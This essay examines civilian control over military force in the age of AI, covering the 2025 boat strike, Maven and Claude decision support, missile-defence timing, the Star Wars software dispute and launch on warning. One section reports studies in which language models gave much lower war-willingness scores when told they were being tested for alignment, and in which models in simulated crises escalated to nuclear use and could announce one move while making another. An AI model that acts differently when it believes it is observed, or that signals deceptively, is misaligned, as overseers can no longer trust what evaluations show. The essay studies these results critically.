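The fullest account of the orders is The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026), which relies mostly on unnamed officials. Three of them said Hegseth had signed an order a month earlier directing special operations forces to attack suspected smuggling boats and kill their crews. Four sources said he also gave Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, the go-ahead to attack this boat. Bradley consulted the command's senior lawyer and ordered his forces to fire.

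Hegseth has confirmed his involvement. The day after the strike, he said on Fox News that he had watched it "live", according to Mediaite's *Trump War Sec Hegseth Bragged on Fox*. In December, he told a cabinet meeting that on 2 September he had wanted to "be the one to make the call", according to Truthout.

Accounts differ on Hegseth's role in what happened next. Two men survived the explosion and held on to a piece of the hull. About 45 minutes later Bradley ordered another missile, which killed them, and two more missiles sank the wreckage. Hegseth said he had moved on to his next meeting and learned of Bradley's decision a couple of hours later, according to Staples (2025), in *Hegseth says he 'didn't stick around' after giving order*. Trump said he had not known about it either, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The Washington Post, however, had reported that Hegseth gave a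 spoken directive to "kill everybody", which led Bradley to order the follow-on strike, according to News From The States. The White House denied this and said Bradley gave the later order, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike* (2025).

There is therefore fairly strong public evidence that Hegseth authorised the attack on the boat and that Bradley ordered the missile that killed the survivors. It is less clear how far Bradley was using his own judgement. If the officials described the earlier written order correctly, it already covered the crews, regardless of what Hegseth said on the day.

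A minister's involvement in the opening attack is easy to defend, because using force against a new kind of opponent is a political decision. The harder decision, whether to kill two men in the water, came after he had left. It carried an obvious legal and political risk, and Bradley had time to ask him. One person familiar with the briefings told The Intercept that there were "no time constraints". Live video allowed the minister to take part in the operation, but it did not ensure that he was present for the decision that most needed a minister.

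None of these accounts describes AI playing a part in the strike. *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, a journalist's newsletter article by theiceman, cites a source who said that Special Operations Command was adamant it had not used Maven. US Southern Command, which is responsible for the region, declined to say what tools it uses. It had previously used Maven to identify a drug-running vessel, which a crew then boarded.

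In March 2026 a senator asked General Francis Donovan, the command's head, to promise not to use AI in a decision to kill. Donovan said of the previous night's targeting, "There were only humans involved. The data was helping us make decisions." Software may well have sorted that data. But the little evidence available for 2 September 2025 suggests that AI was not used, so that case shows the effect of live video alone.

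### What AI adds to the picture

Someone watching a video feed sees one place and has to interpret the footage themselves. AI lets one person follow many places at once and also receive proposals for action, such as Maven's ranked list of ways to strike a target.

Software that ranks the weapons within reach suits a commander, who already has an order to fight, better than a president, whose best choice may be to wait, open talks or do nothing. The software will not list any of these, so the president may spend a meeting comparing three strikes without asking whether to strike at all. Human staffs can also bias a list of options, but a president can ask a general what he left out and press him on the answer.

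Language models can also give a leader an answer without a staff in between. Central Command has had Anthropic's Claude inside Maven during the war with Iran, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Ordinarily, a president's question goes through the Secretary of Defense to a commander's staff, and the answer comes back some time later. The delay is annoying, and every office on the way can slant the answer to suit itself, but someone there can also point out that the question rests on a mistake or that two agencies disagree about the facts.

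A senior person who reads the system alone can misjudge a battle, as happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Singer recounts that General Tommy Franks saw no Iraqi units near several American ones on a digital map, concluded that the Americans were idle, and berated his land commander. The American units were in fact in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups of irregular fighters too small to have their own symbols on the map. A chatbot drawing on the same database could report that there were no enemy units nearby, and its answer would give even less sign that something was missing.

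Some political leaders consult ordinary chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. His spokesman said he did not enter sensitive information. No public account describes a head of government personally querying a targeting system.

### When leader and adviser use the same system

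A second opinion is useful only if it is independent. Suppose a leader needs to know whether a convoy is carrying missiles, and an AI system and an officer are each right 80 per cent of the time. If the officer judges independently of the system, the two will agree in 68 per cent of cases, and when they agree they will be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. They will disagree in the other 32 per cent, which gives the leader a reason to look again. If the officer simply repeats the system's answer, the two will always agree and will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. When they agree, the leader can't tell from the conversation whether the officer's view is independent.

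This is the main reason to fear that shared AI will weaken independent military advice. Officers would still attend the meeting and speak frankly, but they would have little to add. Johnson had some protection because the CIA sent him its own assessments of the bombing, which were often gloomier than the military's.

American presidents may keep some of that protection. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and think these will probably develop separate AI systems. A president could then receive competing machine assessments, which would be confusing in a crisis but would at least reveal disagreement. The protection would be weaker if the organisations bought the same model or used the same data, and all the combatant commands already use Maven.

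Echevarria expects machine analysis to make officers' advice harder to overrule, and thinks politicians may respond by buying analysis of their own. He foresees an arms race in which the company with the best record of predictions becomes a third party in discussions between politicians and officers. That company might not strengthen the politicians' position. He also imagines the military censuring some commanders for ignoring the official analysis and dismissing others for not knowing when to ignore it. His forecast that advice will become too powerful seems to conflict with the worry that shared systems will make it too empty, but ministers could find military advice harder to reject even as it became less useful.

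Better information can also strengthen civilian control because, in Feaver's terms, it makes officers easier to monitor. A minister who can look up how many of last week's strikes killed more civilians than planners had estimated does not have to wait for commanders to volunteer the figure, and an officer who exaggerates the drawbacks of an unwelcome option is more likely to be found out. Vold, as summarised by Erskine and Miller, argues that AI could improve commanders' strategic reasoning by narrowing their options, helping them picture a situation and offsetting fatigue. It could help political leaders in the same ways.

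These benefits depend on who controls the data. If a military command decides what enters the system and who counts as a civilian, the minister is checking officers against figures they supplied themselves. Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, eagerly collected statistics on the Vietnam War, including counts of enemy dead that units had strong reasons to inflate.

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the political scientist Jon Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb argue more broadly that as AI makes prediction easier, whatever people need in order to use predictions becomes more valuable. In war, that means good data and sound judgement. A model might estimate that a strike has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a missile launcher and a 30 per cent chance of killing a family, but it cannot determine whether destroying the launcher justifies the risk to the family. Automation therefore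 makes human judgement more important, along with the institutions that agree on aims and keep data in order. It also gives enemies a stronger reason to corrupt the data.

Lindsay and Goldfarb are persuasive about what good use of AI requires, but governments may not provide it. A cabinet that has never agreed on what it wants from a war can still get a ranked list of options in seconds, and the list may hide the ministers' disagreement.

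### The decision to go to war

Most work on military AI concerns wars that have already begun. Erskine and Miller instead study the resort to force, meaning the decision to begin or widen a war. They describe two ways AI could be used in it. A state could let a machine act alone in a defined situation, for example by answering a cyberattack automatically, or leaders could make the decision themselves with advice from software that predicts what an enemy will do. Contractors have reportedly tested such predictive software, including a tool that American special forces used to anticipate Taliban attacks.

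Erskine and Miller set out four complications:

1. **Machine output displaces human judgement.** States deter one another on the assumption that people on the other side feel fear, exercise restraint and understand signals. Ashley Deeks, one of the contributors to their project, imagines an underwater drone that fails to recognise a warning shot.
2. **People defer to the system.** Automation bias makes leaders less likely to use their own expertise, which can fade without practice.
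3. **The system is opaque.** A state may be unable to explain why it went to war, either to its citizens or to other countries, and investigators may struggle to hold anyone responsible.
4. **The organisation changes around the system.** AI can alter a state's structures, culture and chains of command. Erskine and a co-author suggest that it could make a government slower to learn from outside criticism.

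Opacity affects political authority most directly, because democratic leaders have to give reasons for a war. Logan, another contributor, observes that governments produce records as they deliberate, which people later use to hold decision-makers to account. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war could read minutes and intelligence assessments. A future inquiry might find minutes showing that ministers accepted an AI system's forecast, but be unable to reproduce the forecast because the supplier had since updated the model. Logan proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, so that investigators can apportion responsibility without a complete record or full certainty.

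Erskine and Miller call direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", but concede that their proposal "remains speculative". They base this prediction on the spread of AI in other fields, rivalry between states and technology companies' interest in selling to governments. These are good reasons to prepare, but they don't show that a cabinet has yet relied on such a system in deciding to go to war.

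If a government adopts an AI decision tool, somebody will have to fit it into the way ministers and officials already work. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call these people integrators. They work between the developers who build a model and the politicians and officers who use it. They tell developers what kind of decision the model will inform, help choose its data, connect it to existing intelligence and teach users how to interpret the results. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame the design or the user and overlook the integrators.

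Müller and colleagues compare the task with the introduction of naval codes. In 1942 the Japanese navy kept using the same codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers work out where it planned to attack. Better training could have prevented this. But the owner of a broken code can in principle discover the consequences, whereas bad advice about starting a war may never come to light. A government that attacks first because software interpreted troop movements as invasion preparations will not learn whether the invasion would have come.

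Integrators therefore can't rely on experience to correct their settings as a mapping company can. Deciding how strong a warning must be before it reaches the prime minister is as political as setting a targeting threshold, because false alarms may push a government towards war. Yet the integrator may be a contractor or a middle-ranking official who sees the decision as technical configuration.

### Language models in simulated crises

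Researchers have started to measure what language models recommend about war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each scenario described five factors as low or high, which made 32 combinations, and every model rated each combination ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the exercise with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, which brought the total to 12,800 ratings.

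The sentence said nothing about the war, but average willingness to start it fell from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models gave lower scores. The sentence also changed the weight of each factor, shown here as the number of standard deviations by which a rating moved when the factor went from low to high:

| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
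| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The scores fell mostly because the models had become less responsive to factors other than civilian victims, rather than more concerned about civilians. The change in the weight they gave to civilian victims was small enough to be due to chance. Chupilkin did not register the design in advance and tested only one rather blunt sentence, but the effect was large and consistent across models from different developers.

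Longer simulations add time pressure and an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they could announce one move but make another. Claude reached tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation escalated its already extreme choices. In 95 per cent of games both sides issued nuclear signals, such as alerts, which fall short of nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

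GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne wrote the time limits into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

AI models can give different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. When they asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. They shuffled the options each time and let the models' output vary, so the design encouraged some inconsistency. A minister who asked only once would still have no way of knowing that asking again might produce different advice.

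The advice also depends on the model and the country it advises. In escalation scenarios, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. The language of the question can also have an effect. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same scripted crisis in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

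*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found a similar spread between models in the targets they chose. Across 90 simulated crises with three older models, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. A procurement office could make that choice without any minister noticing.

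The rates of nuclear use in these experiments do not predict what a government would do, partly because no cabinet took part. Chupilkin and Payne asked models to act as the leader, whereas a government would be more likely to use one as an adviser. Real leaders also have colleagues who argue with them, allies to consult and populations that would suffer the consequences. Military versions of the models may have extra training and access to secret information.

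The sensitivity to wording is more relevant, because real users also have to phrase their questions. An aide may change the recommendation a prime minister reads by mentioning or omitting that the country has 12 hours to respond. Aides have always framed questions for their superiors, but a good general will challenge a loaded question, while a model may adopt its framing and return a fluent answer that seems to reflect no one's view. If an officer drafts the question and a politician sees only the answer, the officer has influenced a political decision without openly giving advice.

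### Different habits of command

China and Russia are useful comparisons because neither tries to separate politics from command as Huntington recommended. Xi Jinping leads China's Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, through which the party runs the armed forces. Within units, political commissars share responsibility with commanders. The party has never accepted a boundary between political and military authority, so software can't blur one there.

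The party doesn't fully trust its officers. For about a decade, official Chinese military commentary has complained of commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions. Drinkall notes that China has made the use of AI in military planning a national priority, and decision support is an obvious response if commanders' judgement is weak. A system that recommends a move can also record whether the officer followed it. That would suit a leadership that has removed several of its most senior generals since 2023, though this is inferred from the party's behaviour, not from evidence of how any Chinese system works. There are also limits to what the party will hand over to AI, as Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

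Russia has combined strong control from the top with slow decisions lower down. In May 2022 the Guardian, citing Western military sources, reported that President Putin was helping to make decisions in Ukraine at the level of a colonel or brigadier. The sources were anonymous and their governments supported Ukraine, so the claim needs some caution. Russia's defence ministry has since promoted Svod, a system that brings battlefield information together so that lower-level commanders can decide faster. If it works as intended, a battalion commander will spend less time waiting for headquarters. But a general who dislikes delegating could use the same information to overrule the battalion commander sooner.

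American experience with military networks suggests that the effect of AI tools depends on the people using them. Singer recalls that enthusiasts around Donald Rumsfeld expected networks to push decisions down to junior officers. Senior officers instead used them to intervene in lower-level decisions. The sociologist Anthony King, quoted in Defense One, complains that writing on military AI has treated it as a technology and ignored how organisations use it. AI makes it easier both to look down the chain of command and to do analysis at the bottom, so it does not centralise decisions by itself. A leader who already wants to direct operations will find it easier to do so, and one who prefers to delegate can give subordinates better tools.

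The boat campaign offers a small sign of how quickly such habits can shift. According to theiceman, Southern Command's announcements attributed the strikes to Hegseth's direction until early 2026 and to General Donovan's from February. The announcements don't show whether Hegseth stepped back from individual strikes or the command only changed its wording.

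## Who decides to fire when there are only seconds or minutes?

Admiral Bradley had about 45 minutes in which he could have asked the defence secretary what to do about two survivors. Officers who defend a country against missiles have much less time. They have the least in boost-phase defence, which means hitting a long-range missile while its engines are still burning. The engines usually burn for one to five minutes. Presidents Reagan and Trump both wanted a defence that could do this, Reagan through the Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, widely known as Star Wars, and Trump through Golden Dome. Firing such a defence could be the first American act in a nuclear war, so the decision is highly political, but there may be no time to reach a politician.

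### How long does a person get?

Carter (1984) worked through the timing in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, written for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. Ashton Carter, a physicist, signed the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons as deputy defence secretary in 2012 and later became defence secretary. He explained why a defender would want to shoot early. A rising missile is one large, hot target. After its engines stop, a small vehicle called a bus spends about 500 seconds releasing the warheads (ten in his example) on separate paths, with decoys among them. A defence that waits has to find the ten warheads among the decoys.

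The engines of the liquid-fuelled Soviet SS-18 burned for about five minutes, and those of the solid-fuelled American MX burned for three. According to studies Carter cites, engineers could build a missile about the size of the MX that burned out in less than a minute if they gave up a quarter of the payload.

The defence's own systems use up some of the available time. Satellites must first detect the heat of the missile's exhaust. In a simplified procedure described in the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), the software reports a launch only after a hot source appears in the same region on three scans in a row. Computers must also predict where the missile will be when the interceptor arrives, and the report allows 5 to 10 seconds between a sighting and the order to fire. The interceptor then has to reach that point, and Carter's figures for space-based interceptors imply a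 speed of about 5 kilometres per second.

The table below combines these figures with the assumptions that detection takes 30 seconds and the nearest interceptor has 500 kilometres to fly. It allows 10 seconds for tracking.

| Missile | Burn time | Detection and tracking | Interceptor flight | Left for a person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SS-18 | 300 s | 40 s | 100 s | 160 s |
| MX type | 180 s | 40 s | 100 s | 40 s |
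| Fast-burning missile | 50 s | 40 s | 100 s | −90 s |

The interceptor would reach the fast-burning missile a minute and a half too late even if the decision to fire took no time. If the interceptor flew at 8 kilometres per second, a speed the Office used in one of its examples, a person would have about 77 seconds to decide whether to fire at an MX-type missile, but the interceptor would still be too late for the fast-burning one. Carter similarly thought the defence would probably have to activate itself, because there would be "no more than a minute for human decision".

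Carter noticed that in the worked example for High Frontier, one proposal of the time, the interceptor launched 53 seconds before the missile it was supposed to hit. The proposal did not explain how the United States would know in advance when the Soviet Union was going to launch.

A government can give people some more time to decide by paying for more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. Carter calculated that a defence against MX-type missiles concentrated in one region would need 400 satellites, each covering a radius of about 1,000 kilometres. He assumed that the interceptors could fly for the whole of the missiles' 200-second burn. If a person took 60 of those seconds to decide, the radius would shrink to 700 kilometres and each satellite would cover half the area, so the country would need about 800 satellites. Each would weigh 8 tonnes, so the extra minute would be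 expensive.

Lasers would save more time because a beam arrives almost at once. In the table, a laser would give a person 140 seconds against an MX-type missile and about ten against the fast-burning one. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment thought deployment of such weapons probably could not begin before 2005.

### An officer, an alert level or a program

The most familiar way to save time is to let an officer on duty decide. With 160 seconds, the officer could check whether a second satellite had detected the same launches and then approve or refuse. The officer would have to approve the defence as a whole, because the system might need to release hundreds or thousands of interceptors within minutes. The political choice comes beforehand, when someone decides which rank may fire and on what evidence.

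On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for a fighter and believed it was descending towards them. About seven minutes after takeoff, Captain William Rogers fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The rules of engagement allowed him to fire in self-defence without a minister's permission. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the US government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

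The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and missiles and directs a ship's weapons against them. Two months earlier the Office of Technology Assessment had noted that people often cited Aegis as the nearest existing thing to a Star Wars control system. On its highest alert setting, Aegis responded to threats automatically, in some cases within 15 seconds. In July people made the decision to fire, and they were wrong, even though Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. A program told to fire at any aircraft that approached and did not answer warnings would probably have shot the airliner down as well, so the mistake does not by itself show that automation would have been safer.

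Political leaders can also make the decision earlier, by linking authority to fire to an alert level. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that people could take minutes or hours to raise the alert, and that once they had allowed the highest level, the defence would run by itself. This delegates the decision to a machine in advance. A president who raises the alert to the highest level at noon has in effect agreed to fire at three the next morning if the sensors then detect what the program is set to respond to.

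This arrangement gives leaders time to deliberate only if a crisis precedes an attack. The Office warned that designers could not count on that, so the system also had to be able to go from peacetime to battle in seconds. A president could keep it permanently on high alert, but the decision to fire would then be one made years earlier and not reviewed since.

Full automation puts the decision into a rule. To illustrate what the software would do, the Office imagined a system that responds when three or more missiles rise within a minute and orders its interceptors to launch on detecting the fourth. The number was hypothetical, but setting such a threshold involves a political choice. Waiting for a fourth missile avoids firing at a single test or a satellite launch, but it may also let the first three escape, with 30 warheads if each carried ten, as in Carter's example. Setting the threshold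 at one would stop a lone missile but make every space launch a possible target. Engineers can estimate how often each kind of mistake would occur, but the choice between them depends on which risk a government would rather run.

The software would also determine which places to protect. The Office described a tactic called adaptive preferential defence, in which a system that cannot stop every warhead concentrates on defending certain targets. To do this, the system has to rank some places as more worth defending than others.

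In the Office's outline, the computers would fire "based on direction from higher authority if available, or as pre-authorized if not". If an attack cut the president's communications, silence from the White House would count as permission. Designs of the period left room for people at four points:

1. moving the system from peacetime to alert;
2. releasing the weapons;
3. switching to a backup if a battle-management program seemed to be failing;
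4. choosing among prepared tactics for the last phase, after seeing how the earlier phases had gone.

The Office had little faith in having an operator switch to a backup, because the operator would notice only a gross failure, such as interceptors flying off in obviously wrong directions, and might misjudge even that. Having an operator choose tactics for the last phase was more realistic, because the earlier phases take 20 to 30 minutes, but by then the war has begun. The decisions that could start a war are the alert and the release of weapons, and in boost-phase defence these tend to merge.

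### The dispute over Star Wars software

Political leaders need to know whether they can trust a program that may have to fire before anyone can check its decision. David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned in 1985 from the panel that advised the Star Wars office on computing. Neumann (1985) collected the debate that followed, in the participants' own words, in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an early internet digest.

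Parnas held that nobody could know with confidence that the software met its specification, or that the specification was right. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied that no accepted principle of computer science ruled out writing and debugging such a program. He accused the critics of claiming an authority they did not have. McCarthy was right about the principle, but Parnas had argued that programmers could not tell whether the program was correct, not that it was impossible to write.

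Martin Moore, who had written much of the software that destroys stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, offered a more practical defence. He said that nobody could fully test that system either, and that it could kill people by failing to act or by acting when it should not, but that engineers had still made the risk acceptably low. He expected that some system would sooner or later hold "life-and-death authority over the entire planet", and he wanted good engineers to build it. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because an attacking government would try to deceive the system, a problem the Cape Canaveral software does not face.

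Carter had also pointed out that British and German air defences in the Second World War improved raid after raid, until they shot down several per cent of the attackers, whereas a missile defence would have to work almost perfectly the first time anyone used it. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment found no technical barrier to automatic operation, but said that managing a constantly changing fleet of satellites under attack had little or no precedent in any other automated system.

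Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day in August 1985 with the panel Parnas had left, reported that its members accepted Parnas's judgement of the software then planned but hoped to change the problem until it became soluble. Some suggested relaxing the demand for reliability, arguing that a battle would last a few minutes, the system would fight at most once, and it might only have to look credible enough to deter an attack. Horning feared that reliability would be sacrificed first, because it is hard to see before a system enters service.

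A system that only has to deter can miss some missiles and still succeed, but an opponent may not excuse firing at the wrong moment. A president who gave such a system authority to act would be accepting an error rate that nobody had measured.

Major Simon Worden of the Star Wars office had another answer, which the digest quotes from an article by Herbert Lin. Worden said no human programmer could write the software, so AI would have to write and debug it. This sounded far-fetched in 1985 and sounds much less so now, but it would solve only the shortage of programmers. An AI system can check code against a specification, but that check can't settle what the specification should require, such as whether the country should fire on the fourth missile.

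The dispute over software was part of a larger one about missile defence. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), supporters thought the research was promising and a sensible hedge against Soviet work on the same weapons. Sceptics expected attackers to stay ahead unless treaties limited their missiles. Carter's fast-burning missile supports the sceptics' view, since it is a fairly cheap way to deprive a defence of the time it needs.

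### The 1987 law and Golden Dome

In 1987 Congress barred federal agencies from planning or funding command systems that would let certain missile defences open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The ban, in section 224 of that year's defence authorisation act (Public Law 100-180), applied to defences that work in the boost phase or while the missile's bus, the stage that carries the warheads, is releasing them.

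The act did not say what level was appropriate, so a duty officer's decision might satisfy it as well as a president's. It also did not say when the decision had to be made. If a person has to decide after launch, the interceptors in the table allow no lawful defence against the fast-burning missile. If raising the alert is enough, a president could comply hours beforehand and leave the rest to the program. Someone would still be responsible for having accepted the risk, but nobody would have to judge the actual event, as the stricter reading requires.

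Section 5516 of Title 10 classifies the decision to engage a missile as inherently governmental, which under American law means that officials may not hand it to contractors. A company that owned interceptors and sold protection as a service would therefore not be allowed to make the decision. The classification leaves open whether the president, an officer or a computer program run by the government should make it.

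That choice matters for Golden Dome. Trump ordered the programme in January 2025, as "Iron Dome for America", and asked for space-based interceptors to hit missiles in the boost phase. In May he put General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force in charge of it. The timing has become harder since the 1980s because Russia and North Korea both have long-range solid-fuel missiles. The 160 seconds that the SS-18 would have allowed are therefore a poor guide to what a commander could expect now.

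Interceptors in orbit fit badly into a chain of command that gives most of the world to regional commanders. A missile fired from North Korea at Alaska would take off in Indo-Pacific Command's region and threaten Northern Command's, while the interceptor might come under Space Command. A president has to decide beforehand which of the three commanders may fire, and whether that commander may delegate the authority to a duty officer. Somebody must also decide who raises the alert and what pattern of launches allows the software to act. Engineers can build a system that accommodates any of these decisions. If political leaders don't make them, the engineers will still have to program something, and it will become policy without anyone having chosen it as policy.

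Automation that only sorts data would be easier to accept. A program could compare readings from several satellites, discard the obvious false alarms and show an officer what remained. Against a slow-burning missile, this might make the officer's two or three minutes useful. It becomes a problem if planners rely on the time saved to justify fewer satellites or a later decision.

The problem is worse for NATO, because the North Atlantic Council decides by consensus and could not meet while a missile was in the air. When allied leaders agreed at Lisbon in 2010 to develop a missile defence for European territory, they also told the Council to work out arrangements for consultation, command and control. These arrangements have to settle in peacetime the questions that governments would otherwise argue about during an attack, such as whether a commander may intercept a missile bound for one country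 if the wreckage could fall on another.

### Launch on warning in court

Several members of the Star Wars panel were comforted by the thought that their system could do only limited harm. Unless it used nuclear weapons itself, as one scheme proposed, the worst it could do by mistake was hit an innocent launch or a satellite. A mistake could do far more harm if warning data were used for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles at an attacker because sensors have reported an attack, before any warhead has landed. Its purpose is to use land-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them in their silos.

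The policy had critics inside the American government. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, an army officer who had served in Jimmy Carter's White House, argued against firing Minuteman missiles on electronic warning. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough". He also argued that the missiles would hit silos the Soviet Union had already emptied, and that their explosions could destroy American missiles arriving later. He recommended cancelling the option, but his superiors kept it.

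Some evidence supported Odom's first complaint. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated two false alerts in the American warning system, on 3 and 6 June 1980, which engineers traced to a faulty computer chip. But the armed forces could not simply do without computers because, as Borning (1987) observed, warning times were so short that only computers could analyse the data and control communications. A critic in the Los Angeles Times (1985) described a progression from a debate in Congress, to waking the President, to relying on computers with minutes to decide.

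Clifford Johnson, a Londoner who managed computers at Stanford University, took this complaint to court. In February 1984, backed by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, seeking a declaration that having the capability to launch on warning in peacetime was unconstitutional. The transcript of the appeal hearing, the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), shows judges working through much the same problem as the missile engineers. Johnson circulated the transcript himself, with corrections in brackets, so its wording may not be exact.

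His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued first that only Congress can declare war, and that a peacetime launch in response to a warning would start one without its approval. Her second argument was that the Constitution gives command of the armed forces to the President, who may not delegate his discretion to a computer. She conceded that Congress could fix the first problem by approving the policy, but said it could not fix the second, because the President would still not be deciding. To show how often the sensors picked something up, she quoted Hart and Goldwater's count of 3,703 routine conferences to assess warning data between January 1979 and June 1980, or almost seven a day.

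One of the judges stated the theory more clearly than she had. He suggested that if a machine will decide whether to strike, then the decision to set up the machine is itself a decision to fight a nuclear war if certain things happen. This is exactly what advance delegation means, and whoever decided to set up the machine would have made the political decision at that time.

The government's lawyer, John Penrose, argued that the Constitution leaves military and diplomatic affairs to the President and Congress. He did not defend launch on warning as a policy. He said that presidents may fight limited wars without a declaration, and that a nuclear exchange would be limited in time. The judge replied that it "would be very limited in time for everyone." Penrose also argued that Congress had in effect consented to the policy by paying for the equipment, but the judge rejected this.

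The court also pressed Johnson's side. A judge asked whether the President would have needed Congress's permission to intercept foreign bombers approaching American soil in 1940, and Penrose said no. The judge added that a visible ability to respond could deter an attack. Penrose claimed that a submarine off Washington could hit the city within three minutes, and perhaps within 90 seconds a year later. He offered no evidence for these figures, but the argument behind them was serious. If the law requires a deliberate human decision and an enemy can kill the people who must make it, the law may encourage an attack. Feaver had found the same conflict in nuclear command generally.

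The district court dismissed Johnson's case in 1984 because it raised political issues that judges are not competent to decide. In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, that there was no evidence the government had officially adopted such a policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). Johnson brought the matter back to court, and Judge Beezer wrote a later opinion for the same appeals court, but Johnson never obtained his declaration.

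The appeals court's reasoning rested on the lack of evidence about actual military orders. Johnson relied on officials' public statements, and Brisson told the judges that he did not intend to call military witnesses about their orders, which were secret in any case. On this reasoning, a citizen cannot challenge a decision to delegate the power to start a nuclear war until the government has admitted making it.

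At the hearing, Brisson was also asked whether Johnson objected to interceptors, including the Star Wars kind, and said that Johnson did not. It is sensible to treat interceptors differently from other automatic responses, because a mistaken interception can be explained and perhaps forgiven. But the distinction is not entirely reliable, because a government that saw its satellite launcher destroyed, or hundreds of American interceptors suddenly leave orbit, might conclude that an attack on its own missiles had begun.

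### Petrov and the promises of human control

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov had no authority to fire anything. His job was to tell his superiors what the system detected, and he told them this was a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would begin a war with five missiles, he did not fully trust a new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

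Petrov judged the warning partly by the number of missiles, as the system in the Office of Technology Assessment's example does, but his threshold was higher. A defence programmed to fire on the fourth missile would have launched its interceptors in response to a false alarm caused by sunlight, if the reports had come within a minute. His other reasons are harder to put into a rule. A system could be programmed to wait for radar, but ground radar detects an incoming missile many minutes after a satellite does, so always waiting would give up most of the benefit of early warning. Petrov could weigh the missing radar evidence against everything else he knew. It would still be unwise to base a policy on his example, because another officer on the same shift might have passed the warning on, and the incident would now be described as a human failure.

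Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 said that a human would remain in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year, and Biden and Xi agreed on human control in 2024. The American promise is broader than the others because "informing" seems to cover the warning data a president would rely on. None of these statements is a treaty or allows outsiders to inspect a warning centre.

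Promises about who makes the decision also leave a president free to make it in advance. A leader who ordered retaliation whenever two kinds of sensor agreed could say that a human had decided, much as a president could under the looser reading of the 1987 act. Such a promise therefore needs to include when the decision is made, which is why proposals for minimum decision times have attracted interest.

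People who want AI in warning systems often say it would give leaders more time. Software can compare satellite and radar data faster than a staff can, and it may be better at telling sunlight on clouds from a missile launch. A missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, and a president might have ten minutes or less of that to decide, so saving two or three minutes of analysis would be useful.

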